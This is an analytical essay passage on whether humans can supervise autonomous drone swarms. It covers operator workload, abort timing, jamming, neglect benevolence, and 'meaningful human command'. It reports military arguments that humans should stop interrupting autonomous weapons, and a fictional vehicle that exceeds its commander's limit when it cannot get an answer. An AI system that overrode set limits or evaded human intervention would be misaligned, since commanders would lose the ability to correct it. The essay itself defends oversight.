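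The causes of overload are more revealing than its frequency. The longest spell came while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting with only 30 simulated vehicles. On the day important visitors came to watch, overload rose to 16 per cent of the estimates during the first 35 minutes, as the operator hurried to clear traffic jams among the robots and send out more of them. Directing a group is easy only while the operator can leave the details to the software. One operator felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles. It would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones, and a real drone taking off at the wrong moment could have endangered the safety crew, so he had to pick out the simulated ones individually.

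All single-operator totals above a hundred included simulated vehicles, which were easier to manage because they could not get stuck in traffic. On the visitors' day, one operator deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 vehicles once the team had added 30 simulated ones. In the shift with the most real vehicles, 140 in the launch area, two operators divided the town between them.

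The operator also had plenty of help. Other people swapped batteries and watched over safety, and a team leader passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different arrangement for another swarm developed under OFFSET, with five human roles, including a commander who set objectives and adjusted the plan but did not directly command the swarm, a separate swarm operator, and an engineer for the swarm's health. Even with these qualifications, a single person directing dozens of real robots around a mock town for hours is an impressive result, and it makes it hard to argue that large groups are simply beyond one person's capacity.

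### Would the operator notice a wrong attack?

Completing a mission does not show that the operator could have caught a mistake. On the visitors' day, an operator who divided those first 35 minutes equally among the 74 real vehicles would have had about 28 seconds for each. That may be enough to see that a robot is moving, but it is very little time to judge whether it is about to attack the right target. An operator who was also issuing orders would have had even less.

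OFFSET also left out the hardest part of that judgment, which is recognising real people and objects. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives. A correctly read tag left no doubt about what it represented, and the operator saw an icon on a virtual map. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the workload. In combat, the operator might have to decide, without a usable picture, whether an icon marked "hostile" represents a fighter or a man carrying a shovel.

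Two incidents from the exercise show how little an operator may know while a mission continues. In one, the vehicles' position reports lagged by half a minute or more, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one operator recalled. In the other, on a windy day, the operator launched the mission plan at 13:31 while the headset was not receiving position data, and some of the drones began falling almost immediately. The operator did not start trying to recall that type of drone until 13:37, when team members were pressing for action. Neither incident involved an attack on the wrong target, but an operator who could not see drones falling would have been no better able to see one selecting the wrong target.

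Here is what the main experiments recorded about noticing problems.

| Experiment | People | Machines per person | What they had to do | What it recorded about noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 simulated drones | Carry out a changing strike plan | How long drones in need of attention went unnoticed |
| Cummings and colleagues | 30 | 4 simulated vehicles | Find, track and destroy targets over four hours | How much of the time people were distracted |
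| Adams and colleagues | 2 | Dozens of real robots; over 100 with simulated ones | Complete missions in a mock town | Workload only |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 | 4 to 24 simulated drones | Name the colour of a drone that vanished | Whether people could tell which colour was missing |

None of the four studies measured whether people would notice an unlawful or mistaken attack. Cummings and Mitchell came closest, because they timed how long people took to notice that something needed correcting. But the problems they counted were mostly threats to the mission, such as a missed deadline or a drone in danger, and an attack on the wrong vehicle can still happen on schedule. In their most automated version, participants were responsible for deciding whether each shot was appropriate, but the results do not include how many inappropriate shots they allowed.

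Supporters of large groups don't expect one person to watch every machine. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring, which would free the operator to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems. This works for faults that software can detect, such as a flat battery or a drone outside its area. It works much less well when the software has misidentified the target, because a monitor that relies on the same classification will not detect the error. The operator would then have to spot it unprompted, among a hundred machines that all appear to be working normally.

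Researchers could test this directly by giving one simulated drone in a large group a target the commander never approved, without telling the operator, and recording whether the operator objects before the drone fires.

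## Can an attack be stopped once it is under way?

An operator who spots a wrong attack can stop it only if everything between spotting and stopping takes less time than the attack has left to run. Somebody, or some sensor, has to detect the problem, and the news has to reach a person who can act on it. That person has to understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the command has to take effect. Intervention works if:

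detect + report + understand + decide + send + take effect < time left before harm

The times add up, so a fast radio is little help to an operator who needs a minute to work out what is going on. McFarland argues more generally, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, that the people responsible for a weapon need enough information about the attack, and enough control to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

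### The final 200 metres

In August 2026, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg on a demonstration by Auterion on a Maryland farm. The operator selected five spots on a tank and pressed a button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves. If they flew at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the operator had ten seconds between pressing the button and the first impact.

Suppose a farm worker starts walking out from behind the tank just as the operator presses the button. These times for each step are plausible, but all are assumed.

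| Step | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The worker comes into a camera's view | 1 second |
| Report | The picture reaches the operator's screen | 0.5 seconds |
| Understand | The operator notices a figure and recognises a civilian | 3 seconds |
| Decide | The operator chooses to abort | 1.5 seconds |
| Send | The operator finds and presses the control, and the signal arrives | 1 second |
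| Take effect | The drones turn away | 2 seconds |
| Total | | 9 seconds |

The operator saves the worker with one second to spare. If the worker sets out two seconds later, only eight seconds are left and the abort comes a second too late. At 30 metres a second the whole run lasts less than seven seconds, so the operator fails even if the worker sets out at the start. Three seconds is rather generous for an operator who isn't expecting a problem. Cummings and Mitchell's participants took over a minute to help a drone in trouble, though they had to come up with a new plan.

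The target can move too. InternetUA reports that the drones would have followed the tank if it had driven off. At 40 km/h it would have covered about 110 metres in ten seconds, which could have brought it alongside a house that the operator had not considered. The drones struck one after another, so the operator would have had slightly longer to save the worker from the fifth drone than from the first. But dust immediately covered that side of the tank, which would have made it harder to see anyone there.

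All this assumes that the drones still accept an abort during the final run. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600 gave up control for the final dive, while the Harop's operator could abort until a few seconds before impact. The operator must also be allowed to abort without asking anyone, because the ten seconds would run out before a commander reached by radio had understood the question.

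In practice, the last good chance to prevent a mistake comes before the operator approves the strike. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that a human commander currently always checks a target the software has found before letting a drone strike it, although the technology can already work without that check. By his count, drones with Auterion's technology, each flying alone, have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with automatic target recognition.

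The time test is harder to pass when there are several targets, because the operator has to check each one. In Maryland, all five drones had the same target, so the operator needed only one look at the tank. In a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three Auterion drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Defense and Munitions. With the same ten seconds, that operator would have little more than three seconds per target, and the table above allows three seconds just for understanding the picture.

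Other attacks leave much more time. A heavy bomber drone that flies 35 kilometres at 20 metres a second is in the air for 29 minutes, so a nine-second chain fits easily. But the operator still has to be watching. OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024) quotes an account from Ukraine in which two reconnaissance drones set off, followed by two bombers, which found their targets. The operator, Sherstyuk, approved the attack and then talked to his son on the phone while the drones carried it out. A fifth drone went to check the damage. If a civilian had arrived at a target during the call, Sherstyuk might have learned of it only from the fifth drone's pictures.

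### Stopping a group

A single drone either receives an abort command or doesn't. In a group, some drones may receive it while others carry on attacking.

Suppose an operator broadcasts an abort command to 100 drones, and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving it, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 receive it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. On average, five drones would miss it.

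Repeating the broadcast makes it much more likely that every drone receives it. The chance that a drone misses three independent broadcasts is 0.05³, or 0.000125, so the chance that all 100 drones receive at least one is (1 − 0.000125)¹⁰⁰, or about 98.8 per cent. Smaller groups are easier to stop. Ukrainian units have flown up to eight drones at once with Swarmer's software, and Auterion has controlled two swarms of 11, according to InternetUA.

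| Drones | All receive it, one broadcast | All receive it, two broadcasts | All receive it, three broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 22 | 32% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 78% | 98.8% |

Repeating the broadcast takes time, however. If the broadcasts go out half a second apart, the third goes out one second after the first, and the operator on the farm had only one second to spare.

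The bigger problem is the assumption that failures are independent. A jammer blocks every broadcast while it is running, so three attempts may be no better than one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is jamming the whole group for as long as the attack lasts. The chance that all 100 drones receive the abort command then cannot exceed 90 per cent, however often the operator repeats it. With three broadcasts it is about 89 per cent. Usually none of the drones, or perhaps one, will miss the command, but occasionally all 100 will, so the average of about ten is misleading.

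Partial jamming could be nearly as bad as complete jamming. An enemy will probably put its jammers near whatever it most wants to protect, so the drones that miss an abort command may well be the ones closest to their targets.

Shared equipment can also cause many failures at once. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes a field exercise with 130 robots. Each carried an LTE modem and communicated with the operator and the other robots through a cell tower the team had set up. Unless there was a backup, losing the tower would have cut off all 130 robots from the operator and from one another, so they could not have relayed an abort command.

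Drones with direct links to their neighbours can pass commands along, but the speed depends on the method. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) compares two ways for a person's instruction to spread from a lead robot. In "flooding", the robots recognise the instruction as coming from a leader and pass it on. In "consensus", each robot only adjusts to its neighbours, without knowing that any of them is following human orders. Flooding took 20 rounds in her example and consensus took 4,000. If each round lasted a tenth of a second, flooding would take two seconds and consensus nearly seven minutes. Consensus copes better with errors, which is useful for flying in formation, but it would spread an abort command too slowly to be useful in most attacks.

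An enemy who could forge an abort command could disarm the whole swarm, so the drones need a way to check that the command is genuine. But this check could also make a drone reject a real abort command, for example if its code is out of date.

The operator may not know which drones are still attacking. Suppose each acknowledgement also has a 95 per cent chance of getting through. After one broadcast, about 95 of the 100 drones obey, but only about 90 acknowledgements arrive. The operator hears nothing from the other ten or so, of which about half have turned away and half are still heading for their targets.

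Cooperation can make matters worse when an abort order reaches only some of the drones. In the example with the bridge and the fuel depot, suppose the commander cancels both strikes while A is flying to the bridge, B is flying to the depot and C is in reserve. A and B turn back, but C misses the order. If C's software treats the other two as lost, C will take over one of their tasks, probably the depot, because it can get there sooner. Nobody approved a strike by C, and it carries the larger warhead, which the commander never wanted near the houses behind the depot. A and B could prevent this by telling C that the tasks are cancelled rather than unassigned, provided C can receive their messages.

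### Delay and neglect benevolence

Even if every command gets through, a slow connection causes two problems. The operator sees an old picture, and the command arrives late.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested how communication delay affects human control of a swarm. They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated ground robots in searching an open area 100 metres square for 40 coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay fairly close together. Each person did the task once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. With the delay, participants waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order.

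Participants found an average of 19.9 targets without delay and 16.7 with it. The predictive display raised the average with delay to 18.9, which was not significantly different from the average without delay. With only 21 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

Ten seconds is a long delay for a radio link, but sound takes about that long to reach an underwater vehicle 15 kilometres away. The simulated robots also moved at only half a metre a second, so they covered five metres in that time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 200 metres, so with the same delay the operator in Maryland would have seen the drones begin their final run just as the first one hit the tank. A predictive display could have corrected the drones' positions on the screen, but it would not have shown the farm worker, because it extrapolates only the drones' movements.

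Walker and colleagues also introduced the idea of neglect benevolence, which means that leaving a swarm alone for a while can produce a better result than giving it a new order at once. Whenever the operator ordered a new direction, each of their robots interpreted it with a random error. Every two seconds the robots compared their direction with that of their neighbours and turned towards the average, so the group gradually lined up. If the operator gave another order before the group had finished lining up, the errors returned. An operator who kept making corrections could therefore split the swarm into pieces.

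Participants gave about 28 orders on average without the delay and 18 with it, and the swarms stayed better connected with the delay. Walker and colleagues infer that the delay forced people to wait, which gave the robots time to settle. That is plausible, but participants chose when to give orders, so the experiment didn't test waiting directly. But the better-connected swarms also found fewer targets, at least without the predictive display.

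Waiting before giving a new order can be faster, even with a single robot. Suppose a robot slows down as it approaches its goal, covering half the remaining distance every second. It is at 0 metres, heading for a point 10 metres away, when the operator decides to send it to 7.5 metres instead. If the operator gives the new order immediately, the robot reaches 3.75 metres after one second and about 5.6 metres after two, and it takes seven seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the new goal. If the operator waits, the robot reaches 5 metres after one second and exactly 7.5 metres after two. An order given at that moment keeps it there, so the robot is in place five seconds sooner than if the operator had acted immediately.

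Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send an order. Sycara, who worked on both studies, illustrated the effect with a swarm that received a new goal. When the operator sent the order immediately, the swarm split and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the order was sent later. In another example, robots had to change formation, and the best time to send the order was after 20.6 seconds, while 10 seconds was too early. Sycara adds that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the order.

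People can learn this kind of timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants chose when to tell a swarm that was moving into one formation to switch to another. They learned to come close to the best timing, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their performance. A soldier who has to redirect a swarm once, under fire, won't have had the same practice with that situation.

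All these results concern redirecting a swarm, but stopping one can be much simpler. Walker's robots also had a stop command, which made each robot switch off its motors without first having to agree with its neighbours. A quadcopter can respond in much the same way by hovering. Fixed-wing drones cannot stop in mid-air, so a group of them has to turn away, and they might collide if they turn while still changing formation.

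Neglect benevolence therefore gives operators good reason to be wary of redirecting a swarm at the last moment, but little reason to delay a plain stop command. An order to move an attack from one street to the next could leave some drones attacking the first street. Operators may also be unable to wait, since a swarm that needs 20 seconds to settle may be only ten seconds from impact.

### The case against intervening late

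Some military researchers think that people already interfere too much. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* describes a programme in which DARPA and the US Army simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers supported by many autonomous drones and ground robots. An expert on the programme said that when software controlled the swarms, "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". He said that sending a soldier a picture of the target and waiting for a button press took "an eternity at machine speed", and he expected a side that slowed its machines this way to lose.

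The article raises two further objections. First, a robot that needs permission can do nothing if the link to its operator is down. Sending the operator enough data for an informed decision, often including video, takes a good connection while the enemy is trying to jam it. Second, software that people constantly direct will use only tactics that people can think of. In simulated battles, programs that learn by trial and error have found tactics that surprised the researchers.

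Timothy Chung made a similar argument to *Wired* in 2021. He said that when attacks come from several directions at once, people may be too slow to react, and the machines can do better if nobody intervenes. DARPA (2020) names Chung as the manager of OFFSET, the programme that later held the exercise at Fort Campbell. *Wired* was reporting on a DARPA drill held near Seattle in August 2020. According to BGR, several dozen drones and tank-like robots hunted for terrorists hiding among several buildings, and there were too many robots for one operator to watch.

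Operators may also have worse information than the machine. A drone 50 metres from a vehicle has a current view of it, while the operator may see a compressed picture from a moment earlier. Verbruggen warns that operators who take over in an emergency with too little time may rush decisions and make errors. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data on their screens and still misread it under pressure. An operator who intervenes late could turn a correct attack into a wrong one, for example by redirecting a drone from a rocket launcher to the lorry next to it.

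These are good arguments about speed, but the simulations are weaker evidence about mistakes. Breaking Defense points out that software could do all this only in a radically simplified simulation, not yet in the real world. If the software in a simulation nearly always recognises its targets, interrupting it takes time and prevents very few errors. OFFSET had a similar limitation at Fort Campbell, where printed tags identified people and objects for the robots. Chung's claim that machines can do better without intervention may be true of completing a mission quickly, but it leaves open how often a person would have prevented an attack on the wrong building.

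The objection about lost links applies more to approving attacks than to aborting them. Jamming prevents a drone that needs approval from attacking. But if the operator has only a veto, jamming blocks the veto and the attack goes ahead, unless designers have programmed the drone to break off when it loses contact. A military that replaces approvals with vetoes to gain speed therefore also changes what happens when the link fails, perhaps without meaning to.

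### When the machine has misread the situation

A recent trial shows why a person's ability to reject targets is still valuable. In June 2026 the Pentagon tested companies' drones in Swarm Forge, its competition to develop autonomous swarms. InternetUA reports that the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations, but military commanders rejected the targets. A defence official suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert.

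Faster drones would only have attacked the pickups sooner. The people had information that the software lacked or had failed to use, and they didn't need to react at machine speed because the drones were waiting for their answer. Software that compared each proposed target's position with the boundary could also have rejected these pickups, but it would not have rejected a white pickup parked inside the boundary. The official described people in these trials as "on the loop", but a person who has to confirm a target before the attack is in the loop by the usual definition. The trial is good evidence that requiring approval before an attack can prevent mistakes, but much weaker evidence that somebody could have stopped the same drones in their last ten seconds.

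Whether a late abort does more good than harm depends on how often the machine and the operator are wrong. Suppose a force launches 1,000 attacks and the software has chosen the wrong target in 20 of them. Operators watching the final approach catch half of these and prevent ten wrong attacks. They also mistakenly abort 49 of the 980 correct ones, or 5 per cent. A commander who cares only about destroying targets would see 49 lost strikes and might remove the option to abort.

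But the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. If an operator mistakenly aborts a strike on a parked rocket launcher, the force can often try again an hour later, while nobody can undo an attack on a bus. Preventing ten mistaken attacks may then be well worth delaying 49 valid strikes. The balance changes if the launcher is about to fire, or if the weapon is defending a ship against a missile, because a mistaken abort could then kill the people the attack was meant to protect. The case for not intervening is strongest in missile defence, where there is very little time and the target is fairly distinctive, and much weaker for a drone hunting vehicles on a road.

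McFarland points out that armed forces already tolerate some missiles that they can't control after launch, and mines that are left unsupervised for long periods. He also lists "runaway failure", in which an autonomous weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene, among the risks that developers and users should consider. Such a failure could be far more serious in a group of drones than in a single missile, because drones that run the same software may all make the same mistake.

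A stop command can be useful even if it comes too late for the first victims. Suppose 100 drones attack a column of vehicles, with one drone striking every ten seconds, and the operator sees from the first explosion that the vehicles are civilian lorries. If the abort takes effect 55 seconds after the first explosion, six drones have already struck and 94 have not. If each drone has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a broadcast, one broadcast would stop about 89 of them. Three broadcasts would very probably stop all 94 if failures of reception were independent, but if the enemy were jamming the whole group, they might stop none.

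## What can a commander still know and direct?

An operator has to know what the machines are about to hit, but a commander also has to know whether hitting it would still help, which no drone's camera can show. Suppose a commander wants to stop fuel from reaching enemy tanks across a river. One group of drones is assigned to burn the fuel depot, and another to destroy the bridge that the fuel lorries use. The depot burns down at 9:00. The bridge strike, due at 9:10, would now achieve very little, and the commander's own troops could use the bridge that afternoon. Each group's operator sees a mission running as planned. Only somebody who knows the result at the depot and the reason for both strikes would call off the attack on the bridge.

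The commander learns about all this from reports, and the reports differ in age. If six groups each report every ten minutes, at unrelated times, the chance that all six latest reports are less than two minutes old is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. The commander's map therefore nearly always combines information from several times. A lorry that two groups reported five minutes apart may appear as two lorries.

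Sending the commander every drone's video wouldn't solve this, because a brigade commander who watches one feed closely is doing an operator's job and probably neglecting the other five groups.

### From intent to settings

In the armed forces, the "commander's intent" is the commander's statement of what a mission is for. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the Australian definition, which covers an operation's purpose, method and end state. A commander can explain all of this to a human subordinate in words, but a person or a program has to translate it into rules and numbers for a machine.

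Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to "stop the fuel before dawn, and keep damage to the town low." The software compares two plans. The drones can hit the depot now, destroying eight lorries and damaging six houses, or wait until the lorries have left town, destroying five and damaging no houses. Each plan earns one point per lorry destroyed and loses *w* points per house damaged, so the depot plan scores 8 − 6*w* and the road plan scores 5. The software therefore chooses the depot plan if *w* is below 0.5 and the road plan if *w* is above 0.5. The commander's order didn't specify *w*, so whoever set it, perhaps an engineer a year earlier, decided whether the drones would hit the town.

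More meaning can then be lost if machines split a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, as Hepworth and colleagues envisage. The receiving machines may get a task without the reason for it.

| Step | In the example | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The commander states the intent | "Stop the fuel before dawn, and keep damage to the town low" | Whatever the commander takes for granted |
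| Staff or an operator turn it into tasks | Destroy the fuel lorries by 5:00 | Why the deadline matters |
| Software turns the tasks into settings | One point per lorry, minus *w* per house | How much damage counts as "low" |
| A lead drone divides the work | "Destroy lorries on the river road" | That only lorries carrying fuel matter |
| Another drone attacks | It hits the best match | Anything its sensors can't detect, such as a load of potatoes |

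Soldiers catch many such errors with a back brief, in which subordinates explain the order to the commander as they understand it. Software can produce one too, but the commander would learn something about *w* only if it went beyond repeating the words "keep damage low" and included details such as the six damaged houses.

### Mission command

In mission command, the commander states the purpose and limits, and subordinates choose the means. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though Western armies differ in how they practise it. It suits wars in which messages get lost and the commander can't see everything, and armed forces want autonomous drones for the same conditions.

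Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, applied the idea of commander's intent to robots. He cited the Allied paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy on D-Day. The scattering wrecked the detailed plans, but small groups fought on wherever they were, and the Germans found them nearly impossible to counter. Scharre suggested that a commander could convey intent with guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you".

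That instruction works for a paratrooper, who knows without being told that it excludes the farmer whose barn he has landed in and any German with his hands up. A machine that followed it literally would shoot both. Scharre himself, and later Verbruggen, warned that fully decentralised swarms could be hard to predict.

### How far a machine resembles a subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues consider which of the main principles of mission command can apply to a machine. They compare their answers with those in Bunker's 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

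| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They accept that a machine cannot trust its commander, but think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough. This seems largely right, because a lieutenant who doubts that the colonel will stand by him after an honest mistake will stop taking risks, while a drone's behavior doesn't depend on such trust. But the colonel has watched the lieutenant handle many kinds of situations, and a lieutenant who can't handle one often knows it and asks for help. Confidence in a machine comes mainly from tests, which are a poor guide to conditions they didn't cover.

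Their claim that machines can share understanding with humans is harder to accept. They argue that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. Yet they write that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". If so, it's unclear how anyone could check that a particular drone understood enough.

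Accepting a risk also involves both estimating it and deciding whether to take it. A machine can estimate that a route carries a 10 per cent chance of ambush, but somebody still has to decide whether a wounded soldier should face that chance.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their view with a fictional story in which a person makes that decision. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander puts him in an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes to the hospital: one fast but exposed, one partly covered, and one slow but well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to notify her with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

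On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, adding 2 to 3 per cent. It does this on its own authority and reports it. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues consider this a good example of disciplined initiative, and in the story it is. If the journey takes 40 minutes, the 5 per cent limit is two minutes, and 7 per cent exceeds it by 48 seconds. Waiting for an answer could easily have taken longer. But the software relaxed a limit when nobody could object. An armed drone with the same freedom might go slightly outside its approved area to follow a rocket launcher into a village. Designers would need to separate the limits that software may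 stretch from those it must never cross, and the commander would need to know which is which before launch.

The story is also weak evidence for the more favourable answers in the table, because Hepworth and colleagues chose everything that went wrong in it. A real vehicle might have mistaken a shallow stream for a road. They use the story to reassess Bunker's view, but they also rely on recent advances in AI and a review of research.

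Comparing autonomous systems with people can mislead. In one example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and soldiers start treating it like a loyal dog. It follows the sergeant because a quirk in its training has made it favour familiar data. A commander who believed it was loyal might expect it to stay with the sergeant under fire, but would have no basis for that expectation.

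### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much people must direct a weapon, with "meaningful human command". A human would set the intent and limits and keep ultimate authority, while the machine would choose how to act within those limits. They argue that constant supervision gives up the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous machines and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Armies already assign responsibility through command. Hepworth and colleagues see no real gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions leads to the use of any weapon.

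Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different proposal. According to Hepworth and colleagues, she based her proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak for themselves. In her "advance control directives", people would specify beforehand what an autonomous system may do across a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues instead start from existing military doctrine and delegate authority within a commander's overall intent.

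For weapons, the advantage of Devitt's version is that a commander can read through the permitted actions, much as with Golden Horde's playbook. An instruction to act within the commander's intent leaves more to the software's interpretation. But as in medicine, a directive can fail when it is applied to a situation its author didn't have in mind. For example, someone who refused a ventilator ten years ago may have been thinking of a long decline from dementia rather than three days of pneumonia.

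The dispute over command versus control is partly about how control is defined. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and object that this demands too much. But Musco Eklund found that the parties to the debate never agreed that an operator must always be able to cancel an attack. Limits that a commander sets before launch could also count as control. Hepworth and colleagues also play down the original worry when they write that it would be difficult to point to a successfully deployed, fully autonomous weapon, since the Harpy seems to be one.

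Their argument about responsibility is stronger, but it proves less than they suggest. Holding a commander responsible for an attack doesn't give that commander any more information about it. A colonel may accept full responsibility for a strike without having known that it was going to happen.

### When the purpose no longer applies

A machine can also follow its instructions correctly after the reason for them no longer applies. Suppose the enemy tank crews in the fuel example surrender at 8:50, and families start crossing the bridge to escape the fighting. A lieutenant with orders to blow it up would see the crowd, perhaps notice white flags on the far bank, and ask whether anyone still wanted the bridge destroyed. The drones detect a bridge at the expected place and time, and they attack because nobody listed the crews' surrender as a reason to stop. This is more troubling than a malfunction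 because the system would not alert anyone to a problem.

Designers could add conditions, such as cancelling the strike if no military vehicle has approached the bridge for 20 minutes. That would save the families here, but it would also cancel the strike if an enemy column was late. Such conditions also cover only the changes that someone foresaw.

More capable software might compare its observations with the stated purpose and infer that the strike has become pointless. But it could also infer wrongly that its orders no longer apply, or even select a different target as a better way to serve the purpose. The commander would then depend on the software to determine when to depart from its orders, which is where the comparison with a trusted subordinate is weakest.

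Some human subordinates have also carried on with orders long after they stopped making sense, as the crew of U-853 did when they sank the *Black Point*, so humans and machines differ in degree here. But a person on the spot can notice something that nobody thought to ask about, and a commander who sends a machine instead has to notice more from a distance.

### Systems under different commanders

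Two groups of machines can each obey their own commander and together do something that neither commander wanted. In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. Seller A's software set its price at 0.9983 times seller B's, and seller B's software set its price at 1.270589 times seller A's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by about 27 per cent, and it reached nearly $24 million before anyone stepped in.

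Something similar could happen between two brigades fighting side by side. Suppose that whenever the northern commander's drones lose one of their group, they send two more to the place where it disappeared. The southern commander's drones shoot down any unidentified drone that crosses the boundary between the brigades. One northern drone loses satellite navigation and strays across. The southern group shoots it down, and the northern group sends two more. The southern group shoots those down too, and the northern group sends four, then eight, then sixteen. If each round takes two minutes, the northern group loses 31 drones in ten minutes. The northern commander hears that something near the boundary is destroying drones, and the southern commander hears that unidentified drones are arriving in growing numbers. Both reports are true, and both commanders could reasonably conclude that the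 enemy is attacking.

Identification signals should prevent two friendly groups from fighting each other, but the equipment can fail, as a British Tornado's did in 2003. The commanders could also share their plans, but if software revises a plan every few seconds, the shared version is soon out of date. A common superior could order both groups to stop, but would first have to work out that they were fighting each other.

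It's hard to say how likely such accidents are. Hepworth and colleagues find that research on how people and robots interact almost never addresses "unity of effort", the term armies use for getting different forces to work towards the same goal.

### How an adversary might read a swarm

Adversaries don't share plans, so they have to infer each other's intentions from movements. Suppose 40 uncrewed boats are patrolling off a disputed coast and a storm disables one of those nearest the shore. The software sends ten others to cover the gap, and they all turn towards the coast at the same moment. On the coastal state's radar this could look like the start of an attack, because ten crewed boats would normally turn together only if someone ordered it. If an officer telephones to ask, the patrol's commander may truthfully reply that nobody ordered the turn, but the officer can't tell whether this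 is true, because a commander planning a surprise attack would say the same thing.

People have misread innocent movements before. In January 1995 Russian early-warning crews detected a rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Even a perfect notification system would be of limited use with the boats, because the commander could not announce a turn that nobody had predicted.

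Uncrewed machines may sometimes make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the United States had already lost the drone and had time to decide how to respond. A state that sees ten boats heading for its harbour has to decide how to respond before it knows what they will do. If its coastal defences also react automatically, the shooting may start before either commander has read a report.

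### The US command and its software

The United States is now reorganising its forces around such machines. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is to become a four-star functional combatant command by 1 October 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which relays the official release. Combatant commands direct US forces in operations, and a functional one is responsible for a type of activity, such as transport, instead of a region. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command would also have "service-like authorities". Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

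At the start of December the command had an approved mission but no permanent commander, and it still lacked the legislation that a new combatant command requires. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set deadlines of 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's authorities and 7 January for nominating a commander. If Congress passes nothing, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could then begin work with those delegated powers. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's new initiatives to face a long process.

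The approved mission is to lead the Pentagon in autonomous warfare by working with the armed forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This is mostly about supplying machines. The passages that Vincent quotes don't specify who would command the machines in battle, approve their targets or be able to stop them. In October West and Strasiser had proposed to judge success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Measuring speed will probably make the programme faster, but the published summary includes no similar measure of whether commanders understand what they receive. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons would presumably still apply to the new command.

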